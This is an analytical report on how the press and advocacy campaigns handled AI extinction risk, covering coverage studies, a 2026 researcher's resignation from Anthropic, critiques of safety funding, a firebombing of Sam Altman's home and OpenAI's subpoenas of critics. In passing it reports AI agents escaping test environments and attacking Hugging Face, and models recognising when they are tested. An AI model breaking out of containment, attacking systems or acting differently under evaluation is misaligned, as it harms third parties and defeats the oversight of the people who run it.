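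| Study | Articles | Period | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* | July 2021 to June 2022 | A cautious tone, with very little about doom |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites | 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 | Language of danger in 37.7% of articles before ChatGPT and 44.8% after |
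| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 that reported harms | January 2022 to October 2024 | Societal risks in 50.6%, legal risks in 32.9%, existential risks in 7.24% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 that reported harms | January 2022 to October 2024 | Different priorities by country and, in the US, by political leaning |

Ryazanov and colleagues found the clearest shift towards alarm. They used software that labels the kind of situation each sentence describes. For example, it labels a sentence about artists warning against AI images as a warning, with the artists as the speakers. Warnings tripled as a share of all labels after ChatGPT's launch. Two people also read 200 sentences about danger from each period, and the share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds.

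Much of this rise came from sentences about fraud, cheating and other abuses of particular tools. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to 28% by one reader's count and 30.5% by the other's. Some of those may have been about extinction. The sample includes two months of coverage after the pause letter but ends the day after the Center for AI Safety released its statement.

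The amount of coverage changed much more than its tone. The sample contains an average of 132 articles a month before ChatGPT's launch and 842 a month after it. Articles mentioning danger rose from about 50 a month (37.7%) to about 377 (44.8%). If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 a month, so more than four-fifths of the increase came from the growth in AI coverage as a whole. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true growth was perhaps smaller. Even so, ChatGPT probably did more to bring the dangers of AI to readers' attention than any change in how reporters described them.

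The 27-country study is the best evidence on news coverage of extinction risk. Allaham and colleagues downloaded 42,853 articles and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out those that reported harms and sort the harms by type. Lost jobs and political deception made up most of the societal risks. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, which is 7.24% of those that reported harms and 2.8% of all the articles downloaded. Environmental harm came last of the six categories, at 1.86%. In a test on 1,060 harms, the model put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category, but errors on that scale are unlikely to explain a gap between 7% and 51%.

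Outlets on the right mentioned existential risk slightly more than outlets on the left (9.1% against 6.8%). The six-country study has no separate category for extinction and groups it under failures and limitations of AI systems. Within that category, right-leaning American outlets wrote about AI that might annihilate humanity or escape control, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but no counts. Right-leaning outlets wrote more often about misuse (43.1% of their articles) and discrimination (36.1%), including complaints that chatbots favour the left.

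Coverage also differed by country, with economic and environmental harms appearing in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. This team's two studies are not independent confirmation of each other, because both use the same news database for the same months.

Vicsek and colleagues found that, of the 208 articles they studied, 46% put more weight on benefits and 37% put more on costs. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. Caution in these articles is almost the opposite of alarm, since a reporter who thinks AI works poorly has little reason to fear superintelligence.

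### Why the studies seem to disagree

The two teams asked different questions. Ryazanov and colleagues would count a story about an email scam written with ChatGPT as danger, and Allaham and colleagues would count it as a societal or legal risk, but neither team would count it as doom. Reports of danger can therefore rise sharply while mentions of extinction stay rare. Ryazanov and colleagues also calculated their percentages from all articles that mentioned AI, while Allaham and colleagues used only those that reported harms.

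The choice of outlets also affects the findings. Ryazanov and colleagues left out sites that require a subscription, and Allaham and colleagues could not download most articles behind paywalls. Vicsek and colleagues found differences even among the three newspapers they studied, all of which charge for access. *The Wall Street Journal* stressed benefits in 58% of its articles, twice the share in *The Washington Post*.

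In a fifth study, João Magalhães and Rik Smit read AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but they also presented its spread as inevitable. A count of positive and negative stories would miss this framing. Magalhães thinks it served the big technology companies. The framing would also hurt groups that want to stop AI, because people who fear AI but think it is inevitable may see no point in a ban.

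On this evidence, the press wrote far more between 2021 and 2024 about jobs, deception, privacy and whether the technology worked than about doom. But none of these samples runs past October 2024, so they miss the events of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and the resignation from Anthropic made extinction a leading story in September. Allaham and colleagues could measure the change fairly easily by applying the same search terms and categories to articles from that autumn.

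### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

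Two days later Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared it to earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", reached about 1 million in 48 hours.

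Seniority can't explain the difference, because Leike and Sharma had led safety teams and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Lichtenberg gives more weight to the timing. Opposition to data centres had grown into a majority view since February, and politicians from both American parties responded to Coxon within about two days. Senior colleagues also backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Forlini adds that the attack on Hugging Face had given people a concrete example of AI going rogue. The post also got some help from a newspaper exclusive that ran alongside it, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. So much changed between February and September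 that nobody can say which of these factors mattered most.

Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so Coxon's enormous audience is not evidence that his warning was better founded than Sharma's.

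### The demand for evidence

Several journalists wanted proof of Coxon's claims. Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and asked for specific examples of negligence that someone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed no private information about what they did. Forlini largely agreed, though she thought he had made it easier for other researchers to speak out.

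His post made at least three separate claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Type of claim | What a reporter could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who build AI think it could kill everyone by 2030 | A report of what colleagues believe | Whether other employees say the same |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | An accusation | Documents, particular decisions and the companies' replies |
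| AI could kill everyone by 2030 | A forecast | The reasoning, and the incidents that support it |

Coxon's claim about colleagues' beliefs held up fairly well. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The day after the post, Fortune (2026) quoted Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". These people all worked on safety and had volunteered their views, so reporters still could not tell what most of the staff thought.

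The demand for documents fits the accusation best, but Coxon was much milder about that accusation in interviews than in his post. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes his fear as structural, in that he thought even a careful company would come under pressure to cut corners if the race continued.

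Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recalls the internal documents that made Frances Haugen's revelations about Meta and Edward Snowden's about the National Security Agency so damaging. Those documents described what the organisations had already done. A leaked memo from Anthropic might show that executives had ignored a danger, but no leaked document could prove the forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2030.

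### How outlets handled what they could not check

Journalists' basic method was to attribute every claim to Coxon and try to contact everyone involved. PBS and Fortune reported in identical sentences that Coxon had not responded to messages and that the companies had not immediately responded. The wording apparently came from a shared agency report, so the two articles were probably not independent reporting.

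Some outlets reported relevant facts alongside the forecast. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reminded readers of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had failed to notice, and added that systems from Anthropic and Meta had also broken out of test environments. This context is useful because it shows that the fear of losing control has some basis. It doesn't show how likely extinction is, though a reader could easily think it does.

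Mills asked about money and found that Coxon had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Gizmodo called Coxon a "doomlord" and mocked his overnight fame, but it was fair enough to repeat this detail. Mills also reported that Coxon still held shares in OpenAI. A story that mentioned only the lost Anthropic shares would have made him sound more disinterested than he was. The slowdown he wanted would probably lower the value of his OpenAI shares, so his finances seem to support his sincerity, unless frightening people really does help sell AI.

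Anthropic eventually responded, telling City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities. City AM put the share sale at the centre of the story with its headline, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Others wrote about who might be behind Coxon. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI developer Ben Goertzel (2026) thought Coxon sincere but called the episode part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" by a movement Coxon had joined before working at either company. Pirate Wires then reported, from unnamed sources, that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said that no outside organisation was involved. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a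 media superstar*, copied the claim to the forum Free Republic without adding evidence. If a firm did book the interviews, readers should have been told, but that would not make his warning false.

### Four choices for a reporter

The choice of whom to quote can set the tone of a story. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of articles stressed benefits when everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product discussed, compared with 12% when nobody quoted had one. University researchers often had a stake too, because they were describing systems they had built. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those stressed costs. Some of this pattern comes from the subjects covered, since a product launch attracts the people who made the product, but reporters can still seek other sources.

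For a story like Coxon's, colleagues can confirm what people inside the company believe, and independent security researchers can explain what happened at Hugging Face. To assess the forecast, a journalist needs a source who understands the technology but has neither shares in an AI company nor a grant from a safety funder. Such people are hard to find at short notice, which may be why the same few names keep appearing. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of 30 years of American and British coverage in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space.

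Journalists should report probabilities more carefully, stating who made each estimate, what event and period it covers, and that it is a personal judgement. Axios listed Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance that AI causes human extinction, while Lichtenberg gave the same range as the chance of an "AI-driven catastrophe", which billions of people could survive. Axios also cited Dario Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is vaguer still. Listing these figures together makes them look like rival measurements of the same thing.

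The Boeing comparison has a similar problem, because engineers estimate crash risk from tests and millions of flights, and nobody has comparable data on superintelligence. It does convey how large a one-in-ten risk is, and Axios was right that insiders can become too used to such numbers. A clearer sentence would be: "Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, though nobody knows how to measure this." This is longer than "a 10% p(doom)", but readers don't need to know the jargon to understand it.

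Reporters should mention funding when it could reasonably change how much a reader trusts the speaker. Politico's readers needed to know who paid the fellows because the fellows were advising lawmakers on subjects their funder cared about. The same applies to a researcher who owns shares in OpenAI or a group that takes money from AI investors. The disclosure should appear beside the quotation because readers may not reach the last paragraph. Reporters still have to check whether a claim is true after disclosing who funded it.

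Forecasts and findings are easiest to separate when each has its own sentence. "OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face" reports an event that investigators could reconstruct, while "Coxon expects superhuman systems that can hack anything" reports one person's forecast. Some of his other statements fall between the two, such as his remark to Axios that models now know when people are testing them, which a reporter could compare with published test results. The story should also explain why someone might base the forecast on the attack, and where others disagree. Without that explanation, some readers will take the attack as proof that extinction is coming, and others will dismiss the attack along with the forecast.

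## The main objections to the campaigns and the replies

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the campaigns. Some say that warnings about extinction help AI companies, while others say that rich donors manufactured the public's distrust of those companies. Some find the campaigners too timid, and others blame them for a firebomb. These complaints can't all be true of the same organisation, but the movement is varied enough that several could be true of some part of it. Because the complaints are about the campaigns, advanced AI could still be dangerous even if they were all correct.

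### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A few days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, four researchers whose work the letter had cited replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which promotes ethical AI development. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said that companies were already exploiting workers and taking data, that synthetic media was spreading, and that power was concentrating in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies document their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted the people affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists and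 workers traumatised by filtering model outputs.

They went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of these harms, since it mentioned propaganda and lost jobs and called for audits and liability. But their main argument doesn't depend on that claim. It assumes that people have limited attention for AI, that talk of extinction uses some of it up, and that this attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. DAIR repeated the reply in May, after the Center for AI Safety's statement. Popular Science quoted the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that it would be reckless to ignore present harms and equally reckless to prioritise them exclusively. Few people would disagree, but he didn't say what should happen when there isn't time for both.

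Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts differed in content but not style. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how much it would matter.

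The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
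| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they used a stricter standard, which the table also uses. The only hint of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which just missed that standard (adjusted *p* = 0.051). Study 3 was larger and found no such fall. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

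This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, because each participant saw only five, on one occasion. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

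The experiments also can't show what happens in a parliament or a research council. Someone filling in a survey can rate both dangers 8 out of 10, but a committee with one free afternoon has to choose whom to invite. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, therefore treats the experiments as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but leaves open whether institutions shift their agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

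Officials certainly spent some time on extinction risk. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of an AI doomsday, notes that the question had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by late 2023. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But neither fact shows that officials did less about present harms than they otherwise would have.

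*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that concern about existential risk did not lead lawmakers to do less about AI's other harms. It points out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter provoked the objection. The Newsom example is weaker now, because in 2025 he signed SB 53, a law on the largest AI companies that safety groups had supported. But the passage of SB 53 doesn't show that it displaced a law on other harms. Someone could test the objection by counting the hearings, bills and officials devoted to each kind of harm before and after spring 2023.

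Whether AI safety takes money from other research on AI probably depends on the funder. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation weighed AI safety against causes such as malaria and pandemics, so without AI safety it would probably not have paid for audits of hiring software instead. A public research council with a fixed budget for AI is more likely to face a direct choice. Funding for AI safety may also do indirect harm. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to the opposing camps have polarised the field. She said policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

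### Do the warnings serve the industry?

Other critics suspect that companies' warnings about their own products are a form of promotion, because a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. DAIR's Dylan Baker called the May 2023 statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signatories were in effect shouting "hold me back!"

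In April 2026 AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making in Europe, published a more political version of the objection, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). It begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met in a New York hotel and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something new by talking about catastrophes that have not happened, which makes documented harms look small and lets the companies pose as the only people able to control the technology.

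The evidence for this claim is mostly a sequence of events. In 2021 the European Commission did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In spring 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, company heads signed warnings about extinction. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the Center for AI Safety's statement and seconds later praised voluntary rules designed by the companies. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

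The same sequence could have occurred if ChatGPT had alarmed politicians and ordinary lobbying about costs had then worn them down. Kayser-Bril writes only that the call for a moratorium "perhaps" had some other objective. The Future of Life Institute credits the pause letter with strengthening the same law. Kayser-Bril also overstates the industry's part in the warnings. Non-profits organised both letters, and Sam Altman, who had most to gain from the supposed strategy, criticised the first one.

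Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, because frightened lawmakers tend to regulate. Kayser-Bril agrees that even the nuclear industry always minimised its risks, and takes this to show how new the AI companies' approach is. The nuclear industry's behaviour could equally show that frightening people is a bad way to avoid regulation.

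The suspicion about rules that favour large companies has a sounder basis. Suppose a licence to train AI models costs $10 million a year. A company with billions in revenue would barely notice, but a start-up with $5 million could not afford it. An established company might therefore welcome the licence, whether or not it made anyone safer. Political committees backed by Meta and technology investors make almost the same accusation, that safety groups promote rules that would favour Anthropic.

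The claim that warnings about AI are an industry strategy can't explain the campaigners who want development halted. MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI are asking governments to forbid what the leading companies hope to sell next. The claim also can't explain why OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given money to a political committee that fights state rules on AI.

In September 2026, just after company heads called for a slowdown, Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance and warfare, took a position that did not depend on their motives. "We can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say," its director, Evan Greer, said in the group's *Statement* (2026), but people should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. Greer wanted strict regulation to address both existing and future harms, written with advice from independent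 experts and the communities most affected. Greer also said the rules should not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

That seems the right way to use the objection. An executive's motives are a reason to look for evidence elsewhere and to ask who would pay for each proposed rule, but they don't make the danger smaller. However, Greer's conditions may be hard to meet together. Anyone can copy and alter an open model once it is public, so a law strict enough to stop a dangerous model would probably restrict open models too.

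### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, said that Americans had not come to distrust AI on their own, and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who also attacked *The AI Doc*. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, the Fortune journalist Eva Roytburg (2025) reports Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk from AI. The donors included Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

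The total is believable, but "study or mitigate" covers much more than persuading the public. Weiss-Blatt's map of the groups involved includes university laboratories as well as campaigners. In 2024 and 2025 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $519 million to technical safety, security and field-building, and that money mostly pays for researchers and training. If the estimate covers all of Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, it includes the $30 million that went to OpenAI in 2017.

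Known spending on publicity is far smaller. The Tarbell Center has received $26 million for journalism since 2022, MIRI spent $7.1 million in total in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign, which began after Sacks's accusation, could cost $8 million. Together these come to about $41 million, or 4% of the billion. This leaves out ControlAI, the film campaigns and much else, but the omitted spending would have to be more than ten times this total for publicity to make up half of the billion.

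Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that much of its work supports scientific and technological progress. It said that AI has "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks, and that it funds nonpartisan work on managing them. Open Philanthropy thus answered the suggestion that it hates technology, but not the more useful question of how much it spent on changing public opinion.

Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, including what their newspapers may print, so the donors' effect can't be inferred from this gap. A better comparison would use countries where the press is free and these donors have spent almost nothing. If people there distrust AI as much as Americans do, the money probably didn't cause Americans' distrust.

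People's worries about AI are also a problem for Sacks's argument, because a successful propaganda machine would presumably have left them afraid of the danger it was warning about. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, and are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". Campaigners have found the same thing, to their disappointment. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. Concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

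Trump's officials took up the theme again in September 2026. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its head, Pete Hegseth, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Nolan and Forlini (2026) observe in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. The attacks may have drawn attention to the movement, though other events that month may also explain the growth in hostility.

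Complaints about the same money also come from the left. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruists promise to help distant strangers but increasingly fund one another. If so, the money is poorly suited to brainwashing people outside the movement.

Weiss-Blatt has a stronger case for calling the network "top down". Hundreds of organisations use similar language and many of them share a few donors, so a politician who receives ten worried letters from ten groups may be hearing from one circle of people. Adelstein thinks the network is "more fragmented and less sinister". He may well be right that nobody coordinates it, but groups that depend on the same funder can tell what it likes without being instructed.

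### Too close to the companies to oppose them

Sacks thinks the movement is determined to stifle the AI companies, but some of its sympathisers think it is too reluctant to oppose them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to the companies and "too open to handing the future to AI", and that humanists should lead instead. The second charge concerns a belief, sometimes called successionism, that it might be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. Hendrycks makes a related accusation on the same website, that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe of blissful machines and might risk human extinction to create it. This is a serious accusation, and it would need evidence about what particular people at those companies believe and do.

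The charge that the movement is too close to AI companies has better support. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the movement's most important donors, invested early in Anthropic. Many graduates of the training programmes work for the companies, and many of the most likely new donors own shares in them. Suppose an Anthropic employee has promised $10 million of shares to safety groups, and a ban on superintelligence would halve the share price. If the groups won the ban, they would lose $5 million. This conflict of interest can matter even if everyone is honest, because people find it easy to doubt a policy that would cost them money.

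Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its sale of shares to bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres is a hostile source who regards effective altruism as a dangerous cult. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now warns about superintelligence, also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies". He thought they might be reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt the companies too much, but he rejected the idea that they raise the alarm to help the companies.

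Defenders can say that people inside a company learn things that outsiders can't, and may be able to stop a bad decision. Coefficient Giving's promise to give away its own shares in AI companies is a weaker defence, because its donors can keep theirs.

The better reply is that part of the movement does oppose the companies. The Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and Fortune reports that it is now the largest single funder of PauseAI. The objection therefore fits some organisations much better than others. It applies to people whose salary, access or future donations depend on Anthropic or OpenAI, but hardly to volunteers who protest outside the companies' offices.

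A group could answer the charge by naming a policy it supports that would seriously reduce the value of the companies its donors own. Voters could then see whether it campaigns as hard for that policy as for those that wouldn't hurt its donors.

### Does alarming rhetoric invite violence?

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a 20-year-old named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026. He then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found kerosene, a lighter and a document headed "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting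 to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, and local prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and no court has convicted him.

If the document is his, fear of AI was part of his motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that it mentioned humanity's "impending extinction". An account in his name had also posted about MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that he had talked of "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with podcast hosts. The phrase refers to the man accused of murdering the head of a health insurer.

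His state of mind is less clear. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, and his parents say his mental health problems had begun recently. Even if the defence is right, what he had read could still have influenced him, because psychosis and a fear of extinction can easily go together. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though in July his lawyers were not asking for that. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a search for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout.

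Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" needed to look seriously at "what they have helped incite". Weiss-Blatt made the argument more carefully. She accepted that Holly Elmore of PauseAI's American branch never advocates violence, but told Fortune that young, anxious people who keep hearing that extinction is imminent may take extreme action without anyone asking them to. She pointed to Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, as an earlier warning. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026.

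The campaigners' weakest reply is that AI executives also predict disaster, which is true but only means that more people might be responsible. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) describes the group's contact with the suspect. He had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one that was ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended no events. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them.

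PauseAI also argued that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because without them frightened people have nobody to urge restraint. Stop AI's account of the suspect fits this argument. He had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting when someone answered yes. The group had kept talk of violence off its forum but had not changed his mind, and he allegedly carried out the attack some months later. One case can't show whether such groups restrain more people than they frighten.

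Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Fortune that people too easily confuse campaigns for regulation with movements that want to destroy technology by force. He thought that ignoring people's concerns could feed resentment and, at the margins, extreme behaviour. He also thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. Anger about AI also has other sources. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. A note there read "No data centers". Princeton researchers counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres.

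Weiss-Blatt's point still deserves a better answer than condemning violence after the event. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that killing them would be self-defence. Campaigners need to explain why it would not be, beyond saying that murder is wrong. Other executives would replace them, the companies would carry on, and governments would have a reason to treat the whole movement as a threat. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community but said that preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort". In practice this means monitoring the forums, saying how uncertain the forecasts are, and giving frightened newcomers something lawful to do.

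Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told Duffy that violent outbursts can make the moderate wing of a movement look more credible. So a moderate group may gain from violence that it sincerely opposes, which gives it one more reason to report threats early. Stop AI did this in November 2025. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces the group's public statement that Kirchner might be a danger to himself or others and that it had alerted security staff at the major AI companies.

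### OpenAI's subpoenas

Months before any of this violence, OpenAI had used the courts to seek information about its critics. At least seven non-profits received subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's lawsuit with Elon Musk, who helped found the company and now runs a competitor.

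A sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to Nathan Calvin's door one August evening as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a group that had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company and had worked on SB 53. In his account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI demanded all his private communications about the bill. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that there were two subpoenas, one for Encode and one for Calvin.

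Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* is the main source for his side of the dispute.

| Point in dispute | The non-profits | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | To intimidate critics | To find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors |
| Why Encode | It had opposed the restructuring and worked on SB 53 | It had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit |
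| SB 53 | OpenAI was retaliating against the bill's supporters | OpenAI never opposed the bill and only asked for it to match other standards |
| A deputy at the door | An alarming way to treat a critic | Standard procedure |

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was funding Encode, which had filed a brief in the Musk case that the court accepted. The public should know if a competitor is secretly paying for criticism that looks independent, just as it should know who pays for a sponsored video. But OpenAI could have limited its request to payments from Musk and messages exchanged with him or his staff. It also asked for Calvin's private messages about a transparency bill, which would rarely show whether Musk was funding Encode. The breadth of the request therefore supports the non-profits' account, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone.

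The case against the Midas Project, a watchdog that had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history, looks thinner. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). OpenAI subpoenaed all of the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, among others. Johnston replied that the group had criticised Musk too, saying he ran his AI company so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". Insurers then refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the dispute, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. A large company can absorb a broad subpoena as a routine expense, but the same demand can threaten the survival of an organisation with one employee, whatever the sender intended.

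## Measuring whether the campaigns changed public concern

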